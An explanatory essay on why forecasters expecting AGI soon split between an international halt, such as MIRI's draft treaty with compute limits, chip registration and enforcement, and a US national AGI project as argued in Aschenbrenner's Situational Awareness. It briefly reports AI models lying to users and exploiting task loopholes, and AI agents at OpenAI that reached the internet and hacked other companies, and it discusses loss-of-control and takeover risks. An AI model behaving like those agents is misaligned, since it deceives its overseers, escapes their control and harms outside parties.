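# Why people who expect AGI soon split between a global treaty and a national project

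## Short timelines and the two responses to them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work as well as a skilled human. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers and forecasters expect one or both within a few years, a view known in the field as short timelines. They disagree about what governments should do. One camp wants a halt, an internationally enforced stop to AI development beyond a set level, with no fixed end date. Another wants the United States to mount a national project, a state-directed, secured effort to build AGI or superintelligence before rival states do. Both camps read much the same forecasts and think governments should act at once because the date is near, but no government could follow both proposals.

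Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. Training takes enormous amounts of compute (chips and data centre capacity), and running the finished model takes compute too. Because developers don't write the model's aims in directly, it can do well in training and still pursue something they never wanted. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, even when they cannot check what it does. People worry most about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human interests and people can no longer correct or stop them.

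AI research is cognitive work, so a good enough AI system could do it, and the better system that resulted could do it faster. This loop is commonly called recursive self-improvement, as in Goldstein's *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026). An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in capability that would follow if the loop were strong.

### The evidence in late 2026

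The best-known measurement comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a human needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance falls to one half. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon does not necessarily work alone for ten hours. The 50% figure describes tasks of that length as a group, and an agent's success rate can vary widely from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed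 at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR's original plot showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, it would pass 2,000 hours, about a full working year, in late 2028. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer tasks and found that models were still improving rapidly.

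The doubling time looks more robust than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's earlier analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if they double every four months, that is only about five months of progress.

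A more serious doubt is that METR's tasks are mostly self-contained, with success criteria that a computer can check, while most real work is messier. METR has started to test tasks that call for judgment, and models do worse on them. When it asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at an 80% success rate, extrapolations of METR's trend give horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI measured on its own internal work and 41 times longer than Google did.

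If AI improves as fast at messy work as at tidy work, a 33-fold gap should push forecasts back by only about five doublings, or 20 months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, and the benchmark trend will be a poor guide to when AI can take over research. Five months of data from one company are not enough to settle this.

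METR has also looked for the feedback loop itself. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, compute and staffing figures, and employee surveys at Anthropic, a leading AI developer, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

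Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders also cannot check much of the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

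Forecasters still reacted strongly. In a July 2026 interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026) for the 80,000 Hours podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave even odds that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028. Less than four months later, after METR's assessment came out, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean, roughly, that a company would rather keep its AI researchers and fire all the humans than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work, which is close to AGI as defined above, would arrive before 2028.

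The group's methods give different dates. Extending the recent rate of progress in a straight line gives late 2027 or a little earlier, while extending employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The group's main model gives February 2027 when restricted to runs in which AI has already sped up progress 1.7 times. Before METR's report, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. The model had therefore badly underestimated the speed-up, and the correction is based mainly on one redacted study. The authors say they wrote quickly and may have made errors, but they doubt that any would undermine the main conclusion.

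Forecasts of AGI by 2027 predate all of this evidence. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, forecast AGI as soon as 2027 in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 manuscript that Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, criticised as too bullish. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, the most famous scenario set in that year, saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. Progress then ran behind the scenario for a while. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, put it at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and a July update put it at about 75%. Late-2026 evidence seems to support short timelines much better than the evidence of 2024 did, but anyone quoting a particular year should probably expect to revise it.

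### Arrival date and takeoff speed

The term "short timelines" often combines two separate expectations. One is about when AI will be able to do AI research without people. The other is about the speed of takeoff, the field's term for AI's progress from that point to superintelligence. Someone can expect automation in 2027 and a slow takeoff, or automation in 2040 and an explosive one.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, keeps them apart, and draws a strong conclusion about the first and only a moderate one about the second. AI is better at AI research than Davidson had realised, and improving faster, so full automation is closer. Whether an explosion follows depends on whether the loop gains speed with the amount of compute held fixed, and Davidson splits the loop into three links:

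- **From better AI to more research labour.** Recent models added far more useful labour than Davidson expected, so this link is much stronger than it had seemed.
- **From more labour to more research effort overall.** Researchers need compute to run experiments, so extra labour could end up waiting for chips. A doubling of pace without faster growth in compute rules out the most pessimistic versions of this worry, but shortages could still bite later.
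- **From more effort back to better AI.** Ideas may get harder to find. The new evidence makes this link look only slightly stronger.

Some made-up numbers show why the strength of the loop matters. Suppose the first doubling of capability after full automation takes a year. If each later doubling takes 25% less time than the one before, ten doublings take less than four years, but if each takes 25% longer, they take about 33 years. The two cases can look alike for the first year or so, which is roughly the period anyone has data for.

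Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reports that the naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Davidson thinks it may or may not compound. Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster, and thinks that is already more than people can handle.

The date AGI arrives determines how long governments have to prepare, whether they plan to negotiate a treaty or secure a laboratory. The speed of takeoff affects how much a developer or country gains from being ahead. A six-month lead amounts to six months of progress at the ordinary pace, but five years of progress if research runs ten times faster. A fast takeoff also leaves developers very little time to find and fix an alignment failure before the next, more capable system exists. Plan A, the AI Futures Project's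 proposal for a deal between the United States and China, would address the speed by banning intelligence explosions and letting AI development continue more slowly.

### How far the camps share the premise

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner have both forecast AGI before 2030, but Kokotajlo wants an international agreement and Aschenbrenner wanted an American victory. Anthropic, which is building the technology, warned in June 2026 that recursive self-improvement might be near (perhaps two years away, in Goldstein's account) and called for a slowdown that rival developers could verify.

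The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the research nonprofit most closely associated with a halt, fits this picture less well. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat the date of superintelligence as hard to predict and its consequences as much easier to predict. Their case rests on the claims that nobody can safely rule out an early arrival and that the result would be fatal, so it doesn't require a forecast of 2027 or any other year. Someone who gives superintelligence a 20% chance of arriving within five years, and expects it to kill everyone, has good reason to want a halt now. Evidence that pushed the likely date back to 2035 would make that person less frantic, but they would still want a halt.

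The date of AGI matters more to the argument for a national project than to the argument for a halt. Kannegieter's doubts about what AI models could do now look wrong, but the same article's point about policy still holds. If AGI is three years off, governments can justify nearly anything to get there first, including nationalising laboratories. If it is more than a decade off, there is time for safety research and for building trust between rivals, and desperate measures lose their justification. Both camps take early arrival seriously, but they do not need equal confidence in it. Several years of slow progress would probably weaken the argument for a national project sooner than the argument for a halt.

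### The two camps

People who want a halt think that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence and that a race leaves no time to learn. On this view, it matters little which country builds one first, because that country will lose control of it. Supporters generally want the halt to bind every country able to train the most capable models, especially the United States and China. MIRI has published a draft international agreement.

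Supporters of a national project start from the rivalry between states. Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give whichever country reached it first a decisive economic and military advantage, and that the free world's survival depended on the outcome. Supporters may also take the risk of losing control of AI seriously; Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control superintelligence. But they doubt that an agreement would hold, and they would rather have a government they trust in charge of the most dangerous stage.

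A national project also differs from what the United States has now, a race among private companies with state support. The companies raise their own money, decide which models to train and mostly decide when to release them. The government buys from them and sometimes restricts them, and by mid-2026 the ties had become close. Goldstein describes reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. He also describes a Commerce Department order to cut off all foreign nationals from the company's two newest models. Yet two months before that order, Anthropic itself had decided to withhold Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities.

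Under a national project, the state would make that kind of decision, and would also decide what to build next, who may work on it and how to guard it against theft. Someone can therefore want the United States to stay ahead of China and still oppose a national project, because they think companies move faster or that no government should hold so much power. Others might accept state control without wanting to race China, mainly because a government, unlike a company with close competitors, could order everyone under its authority to stop.

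## The case for an international halt

The most detailed case for a halt comes from MIRI. Yudkowsky and Soares made it for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team followed with *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), which contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles.

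### MIRI's premises

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Nobody knows how to align a superintelligence with present methods, so whoever builds one will lose control of it.
2. A ban that exempts even one capable country fails, because a superintelligence built anywhere endangers everyone.
3. Superintelligence may arrive soon and without clear warning, so governments must prepare an agreement now.

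The argument depends mostly on its first premise, the book's claim that any superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques" would cause human extinction. Developers cannot read a model's aims from its internal numbers or edit those numbers to give it a goal they choose. Scher and colleagues add that developers have failed at much easier problems. Users can still trick models into producing forbidden output, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite efforts to stop them. They expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake, so developers could not learn by trial and error.

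*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) cites incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet and hacked other companies. These incidents show that developers don't fully control their current models, but are weaker evidence about a superintelligence built after several more years of alignment work.

Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance of extinction, a figure many experts would accept, is reason enough for a halt, so governments don't need to share the book's near-certainty to support one. Nuclear regulators already take strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people.

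A 10% risk of catastrophe doesn't seem enough by itself to justify an international halt. A government would also need to consider how far a halt would reduce that risk, and whether a less demanding plan would do nearly as well. For example, a careful national project might bring the risk down to 3%, while a halt might have a good chance of collapsing into a worse race. The case for a halt is much stronger if, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue, nobody would survive the race, whoever wins.

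Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A deal between the United States and China with no enforcement elsewhere might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. These figures measure the time needed to reach the existing frontier, and nobody knows how much more progress superintelligence would require.

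On the third premise, MIRI wrote in *The Problem* (2024) that it was uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and would be moderately surprised if such AI were still two decades away. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) compares the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. The driver can't see the edge but knows it is getting closer, and so has good reason to brake early.

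### The terms of the draft agreement

The United States and China would found the agreement. At first they would be the only members of its Executive Council, which decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. The aim is for every other country to join, and the council could admit some of them as members. An earlier version on the book's website, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, had a 15-member council that decided most matters by majority vote. The newer design is probably easier for Washington and Beijing to accept but harder for other countries. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would follow the rules through a separate arrangement, as it already does for nuclear inspections.

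**Training limits.** The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps that a computer performs:

- Nobody may use more than 10^24 FLOP to train a new model.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP for post-training, which means further training of a model that already exists.
- Anyone who wants to use more than 10^22 FLOP must first submit the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only techniques on an approved list.
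- Below 10^22 FLOP, developers need no permission.

The ceiling is lower than the amount of compute developers were already using to train models. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP for its V3 model, and MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement puts the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at about 30 as of 2025. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training, so they use compute as a proxy. They set the ceiling low to allow for better algorithms, which get more ability out of the same compute. The separate limit on post-training covers the 50 to 100 models that already exceed the ceiling. Governments can't recall the ones that people have downloaded, but they can try to stop anyone from greatly improving them.

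**Chips.** Within 120 days, each country would register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip) and bring it into a facility open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could still use them for permitted work, such as running existing models.

The number 16 follows from the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic efficiency, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP and two years to perform 10^24, the banned level. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach that level in under three hours. Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to a registered site, and members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement. If inspectors couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, its operator would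 have to switch it off.

A limit on compute alone would not stop progress, because researchers could keep improving the algorithms. Treaty members would therefore also restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on designing and making better AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they work and placing auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, few enough to make such monitoring conceivable. Scher still described verification of the research ban as one of the plan's big uncertainties.

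A Coalition Technical Body would run inspections, keep the list of approved techniques and test new models. Its director could tighten the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Members could also request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site, which the host country would have to open within 24 hours. But the council would have to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. To compensate, both countries would run their own intelligence efforts and receive everything the technical body learned.

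A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then impose extra monitoring, require the violator to give up hardware or call for sanctions. If there were credible evidence that anyone inside or outside the agreement was trying to build superintelligence, members could take "protective actions", including sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities. The attacker would have to justify itself in public and stop once the threat was gone, and every member would promise in advance not to retaliate.

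A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Other countries could still take protective actions against it afterwards.

Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to accept the full agreement at once, so they sketch a path in six stages. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips and promising not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second stage they would set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential information each year about their most powerful systems, and give notice of large training runs. In the third they would negotiate limits and test inspection methods, and in the fourth they would bring the full agreement into force. The fifth stage would be for solving alignment and preparing society,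 and in the sixth the world would build superintelligence safely.

This gradual approach is hard to reconcile with *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which came with advice against smaller first steps that let AI research continue, on the grounds that the situation was already out of control. Scher and colleagues present the stages as one possible path, not a recommendation.

The agreement has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that the council might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had years of success and broadly agreed that their methods would work on a superintelligence. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single, cautious development project under global monitoring. They think meeting these conditions could take decades.

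MIRI acknowledges that a halt would have serious drawbacks. People would go without the benefits of more capable AI, and industry and financial markets would lose money. Inspectors might leak secrets, and governments could abuse their new powers to monitor chips and researchers. The United States would also give up its technological lead, since its advantages in chips and talent would count for much less under a common limit. Anyone who accepts MIRI's first premise should find the loss of that lead easy to accept, but for supporters of a national project it is probably reason enough to reject the agreement.

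### Why MIRI is in a hurry

MIRI's team thinks that governments could verify a halt now but might not be able to later. Developers of leading models need thousands of expensive, specialised chips, and the largest data centres use as much power as a small city, which makes them hard to hide. But better algorithms steadily reduce the number of chips required. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls each year to a third of what it was. On that trend, a level of ability that takes 10,000 chips to reach today would take about 40 in five years. The team expects that intelligence agencies could find a site with 10,000 chips, is unsure about 1,000, and thinks the search could become quite difficult below 100.

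The trend may be much faster. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argued in December 2025 that "catch-up" progress, roughly the rate at which the compute needed to match an existing result falls, might be 60-fold per year. At that pace, a result that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 170 after one year and three after two. No inspection system could cope with that for long, so a halt that allowed algorithm research to continue would soon fail. The research ban is the most intrusive part of the draft, but the other parts depend on slowing this trend.

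Chips are also spreading. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Scher adds that a government expecting inspectors in a year might build a secret data centre first, so a long and public negotiation could make cheating easier.

AI research by AI systems is the most urgent concern. While people do most of the research, inspectors can keep track of a few thousand specialists. Once AI does most of it, inspectors have to find out what every large group of chips is being used for, which is much harder. The draft lets people keep running existing models largely because, in August 2025, those models did not obviously seem able to speed up AI research much. Scher and colleagues accept that if a model could substantially automate AI development, governments would have to control how people run it as well as how they train its successors.

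That point may already have come. METR tentatively attributed most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic to AI assistance. In a conference version of the paper published in July 2026, Scher and colleagues still judged the proposal technically sufficient if governments implemented it at once. By late 2026 this looks doubtful unless governments add strict controls on running the best existing models. Such controls would weaken one of the draft's main attractions, that everyone keeps the AI they already have.

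### Four scenarios

Six months before the draft agreement, in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI's governance team compared four ways in which governments might respond to advanced AI. Its preferred scenario starts with an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and technical tools that would let governments stop dangerous AI projects worldwide. A halt would follow when they decided to use it. The second scenario is a US national project. In the third, "light-touch" development, private companies stay in charge and governments mostly leave them alone. In the fourth, the great powers keep AI below a dangerous level by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. The team rated the risk of four kinds of catastrophe under each:

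| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch development | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the team's own judgments, and they follow mainly from how it describes each scenario. The team describes a halt that countries have agreed to and enforce. It lists "difficult to implement" as a drawback, but this doesn't seem to raise any of the four risk ratings. A fairer comparison would also rate an attempted halt that fails, perhaps after one side has prepared in secret. The table is more useful for understanding what MIRI fears from each path than for deciding which one a government should try.

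MIRI's team credits the national project with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and accepts that a single government could impose safeguards on everyone under it. But the team objects that the project must succeed at too many difficult things. The United States would have to keep its lead, stop rivals from stealing the technology, avoid a war, control an intelligence explosion, turn better AI into a decisive advantage, and prevent anyone at home from using that advantage to seize power. If each of these six steps had an independent 80% chance of success, the whole plan would work only about a quarter of the time. MIRI would put the chance of controlling an intelligence explosion far below 80%, since the team writes that aligning the resulting superintelligence would take a miracle.

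A halt also needs many things to go right, so this arithmetic doesn't favour it by itself. The stronger argument is that if a halt breaks down early, countries are back in a race but can still try something else, whereas nobody gets a second attempt if a national project loses control of a superintelligence. The team also notes that a project could turn into a halt if its leaders saw that continuing was too dangerous. It suggests research into how they would recognise that moment, which they would have to do while believing that a rival was close behind.

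The governance team rejects light-touch development as unstable. It expects foreign spies to steal companies' models, and governments to step in once AI matters enough to national security. Mutual sabotage seems less dangerous to the team, but it works only while each side can see what the other is building and disrupt it in time. Maintaining those abilities might require so much monitoring that the arrangement would resemble an off switch.

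### ControlAI's case for a ban

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to keep AI under human control, reaches a similar conclusion, but its plan is much less detailed. Its founder and chief executive, Andrea Miotti (2026), argues from national security in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*. Governments have always assumed that people control the most dangerous weapons, but a superintelligence would pursue its own objectives, so no state has an interest in anyone, including itself, building one. Miotti sees no technical solution in sight, and even if someone found one, nothing would stop another company or country from rushing ahead without it.

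Like MIRI, Miotti relies on the narrow supply chain for advanced chips. Miotti warns that the chance to monitor it will not last, because within a few years building a superintelligence might take so few resources that nobody could detect the work. A later article for *Time*, *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026), urges governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot.

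The plans differ most in how they begin. MIRI's team starts with steps that the United States and China take together. Miotti wants the United States to prohibit superintelligence at home, make it policy to prevent it everywhere, and work with other countries on a treaty. MIRI estimates that if the United States stopped all frontier development alone, China would catch up in only about six months. Banning only superintelligence would put the United States at less of a disadvantage, since companies could continue development up to some lower level, but someone would have to define that level. MIRI's team sets a specific limit in FLOP, while Miotti does not say what the limit should be.

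Miotti also proposes milder enforcement, through export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation, with no mention of military strikes. This is easier to defend in public, and Miotti points to supporters as far apart as Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. It may also be too weak. Miotti cites nuclear nonproliferation as a precedent, noting that nobody has detonated a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. But a halt on superintelligence has to stop countries from acquiring it at all. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and if MIRI's premises are right, a single such failure with superintelligence would be fatal.

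### Does a halt have an exit?

One objection is that a halt provides time but no plan for using it. Some supporters of Plan A, which would slow AI development without stopping it, say the research ban would also hold back alignment work, because researchers learn a great deal from studying capable models and getting help from them. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) thinks such an agreement could be crucial but finds it unclear which conditions should decide when the limits are relaxed. MIRI's own team listed "not a complete strategy" among the drawbacks of its preferred scenario.

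Scher and colleagues reply that the draft allows a long halt but doesn't commit anyone to one. They think even five years might reduce the risk substantially. The council would hold a review every three years, and the technical body could approve training above the ceiling for safety research. World leaders would know far more by then than anyone drafting conditions today, so it is sensible to leave the details to them. A plan to continue AI development doesn't provide much of an exit either if nobody knows how to continue safely.

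The reply is less convincing about what evidence would justify ending the halt. Scher and colleagues want a long record of success in alignment, but they expect the hardest problems to appear only in systems much more capable than any the halt would permit. Success on weaker models would therefore not show that alignment methods work on more capable ones. Researchers would need a theory good enough to predict how a superintelligence will behave before anyone builds one, and no one knows whether decades of work would produce it. Because the council decides by consensus, either founder could also keep the halt going after the other had become convinced it was safe to end it. The founder that wanted to proceed would then have to leave the agreement.

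### Would enforcement be too dangerous?

Another objection is that the halt could cause the kind of war it is meant to prevent. Under the draft, members must assume that any unauthorised training run above the limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A company that trained a model no more capable than those of 2025 could therefore expose its country to cyberattack or bombing. Countries that never signed would face the same threat for breaking rules they had no part in writing.

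MIRI's team answers that states already use force against technologies they fear. The United States and Israel reportedly used the Stuxnet computer worm to destroy Iranian centrifuges, and both bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. On this view, written rules make such attacks less likely, because governments know in advance what will provoke one and have milder measures to try first. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, describes the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compares it to past alliances between former enemies who faced an urgent common threat.

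The Iranian precedent shows what strong states will do to a weaker one that has no nuclear weapons. It is a poor guide to what would happen if the United States or China found a secret project in the other's territory. The team acknowledges that sanctions failed to stop North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. A threat to strike a nuclear power is credible only if the state making it fears superintelligence more than nuclear war.

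The more governments that accept MIRI's first premise, the less force a halt would need. A government that expects to lose control of any superintelligence it builds has little reason to cheat, but one that thinks it could keep control has a strong reason to, and would probably see an attack on its data centres as ordinary aggression. Scher and colleagues assume that leaders would sign only once they understood the danger, and admit that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to sign.

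Governments could also coerce their own citizens, since a state that tracks chips and questions researchers can use those powers against its critics. The team proposes narrow legal authority and international oversight as safeguards. It also argues that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That is a good argument against leaving companies in charge, but a weaker one against a national project with strong legal checks, which would also take the decision away from companies.

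## The case for a national AGI project

The best-known argument for a national project is *Situational Awareness*, which Aschenbrenner published after OpenAI fired him. MIRI could accept much of it. Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence is near, private companies are unfit to build it, and mistakes could be catastrophic. But he expects any treaty between rivals in a close race to collapse, so he wants the United States and its allies to get well ahead before negotiating.

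He reasons that superintelligence would determine military power and that China could build it, partly because American laboratories can't keep secrets. He concludes that the US government will and should take charge.

### From military power to government control

A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to overpower every rival, even one with nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner compares it to the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army but the American-led coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced. The ground war took 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost tens of thousands of people and more than 3,000 tanks.

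Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to produce a gap of that size quickly. Billions of automated scientists might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. At that rate, a lead of two or three years would equal at least the 20 to 30 years that separated the two sides in Iraq. He thinks such a lead would even let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces first, by finding the rival's submarines, infiltrating its bases with tiny drones and shooting down whatever it launched. If the intelligence explosion were very fast, a lead of months might be enough.

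The Gulf War is evidence of what a technological gap does, but it is weaker evidence of how fast one can open, because the coalition had spent decades building its weapons and training people to use them. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that unknown frictions could slow things down, but he expects robot factories to remove much of the delay in production.

He also warned against dismissing China, when its models were at best comparable to those of second-tier American companies. He thought China could outbuild the United States and steal whatever it couldn't invent. Huawei's best AI chip delivered a third to a half of the performance per dollar of Nvidia's, but making the chips is a small part of what a data centre costs, so a determined government could pay the difference. He expected electricity to be a tighter limit than chips, and in a decade China had added roughly as much generating capacity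 as the United States has in total.

Aschenbrenner expected American companies to have much better algorithms than China, an advantage perhaps as great as having a computing cluster 10 or even 100 times larger. But he warned that an insider could explain the essential ideas in an hour-long call. If a spy copied a finished model's weights, the internal numbers that training produces, China wouldn't need to train its own model. If the stolen model could do AI research, China could use it to start its own intelligence explosion. By November 2026 this warning looked well founded. *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a *New Yorker* article that lists Chinese spying on AI companies among Aschenbrenner's predictions that have come true.

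Aschenbrenner doubts that any private company could withstand a full Chinese espionage campaign. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he writes that adequate security would require extreme vetting, constant monitoring of researchers, work in secure government facilities and physical protection of data centres. He considers the need for this security almost enough by itself to justify a government project.

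Aschenbrenner's other reasons concern control. A chief executive in sole command of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, and wouldn't need the staff to cooperate once AI had replaced most of them. Courts, elections and military law have long restrained the US armed forces, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". Competing companies would also find it hard to slow down together for safety. Aschenbrenner thinks leaving AGI to private companies would be worse than a government project, though he doesn't claim that a government would handle all this well.

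### What he predicts and what he recommends

Aschenbrenner writes that his main claim is "not normative, but descriptive". He predicted that the US government would react to AGI as it did to Covid in March 2020, ignoring the danger for too long and then spending trillions of dollars within weeks. He expected the mood to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, and some form of government project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The intelligence explosion would follow in 2028 or 2029, with superintelligence by 2030.

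He thinks that instead of seizing the companies, the government might work with them as the Pentagon does with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or set up a joint venture in which the leading laboratories merge more or less voluntarily. Companies could develop civilian uses once the most dangerous period was over. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) describes a possible legal route through the Defense Production Act, under which the president can compel companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and can control the distribution of essential supplies. If the government used those powers to reserve the necessary compute for its own project, nobody else could train a frontier model, even though the companies stayed private.

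In the same chapter, Aschenbrenner also recommends the project, calling it the only sane option available. He wants the government to start early, because security takes years to build and a last-minute takeover would be chaotic. He also wants the computing clusters in the United States, a role for Congress, and preferably Senate confirmation of the project's leaders.

If a government AGI project is inevitable, preparing early makes sense, because even people who dislike the idea should want the project to be competent. But if it isn't inevitable, urging the government to prepare for one makes it more likely, so its supporters need to show that it is better than the alternatives.

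*An AI Manhattan Project is not inevitable* disputes the prediction. Modern armies depend on electricity, steel, explosives and computing, yet governments mostly buy these from private producers and often aren't the largest customers. Nationalising an industry is expensive, and a state can usually keep its secrets and its technological edge without doing so. These examples are good evidence about AI that gradually strengthens many industries, but they are less relevant to a system that could disable another country's armed forces within months of being completed. No government would want a supplier to control such a system. The prediction therefore depends on officials coming to share Aschenbrenner's view of superintelligence before anyone has built it.

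### Why he thinks a treaty would fail

Aschenbrenner calls the hope for an international safety treaty "fanciful". His argument is more specific than general distrust of China:

1. Washington and Beijing would accept serious limits only if both understood how powerful AGI would be.
2. Governments that understood this would also see that falling months behind could leave them behind permanently.
3. Each would therefore be tempted to attempt a breakout, meaning a dash for superintelligence by a party that leaves or cheats on an agreement. Each would also fear that the other was about to try.
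4. If the race is close, an arms control agreement would be extremely unstable, at least in the early period around superintelligence.

Aschenbrenner explains in a footnote what he means by unstable. The arms control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of nuclear weapons each. If either had secretly built a few hundred more, it would have gained little, because the other could still have destroyed it. In a world with no nuclear weapons, the first country to build a few could threaten everyone. Aschenbrenner thinks a limit on AI would resemble the second case, because a small head start could grow into a decisive advantage.

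This is a serious objection to a treaty that stops both sides just short of an intelligence explosion and leaves their data centres running. It is weaker against an agreement like MIRI's draft, whose low training ceiling and research ban would leave a cheater far from any decisive capability. If a breakout took three years and the other side noticed after six months, it would have two and a half years to respond.

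The second step also assumes that superintelligence would benefit whoever built it. Aschenbrenner thinks alignment is difficult but solvable, so he assumes that leaders who take the risk seriously will still want to build it first, whereas MIRI expects those leaders to stop wanting to build it at all.

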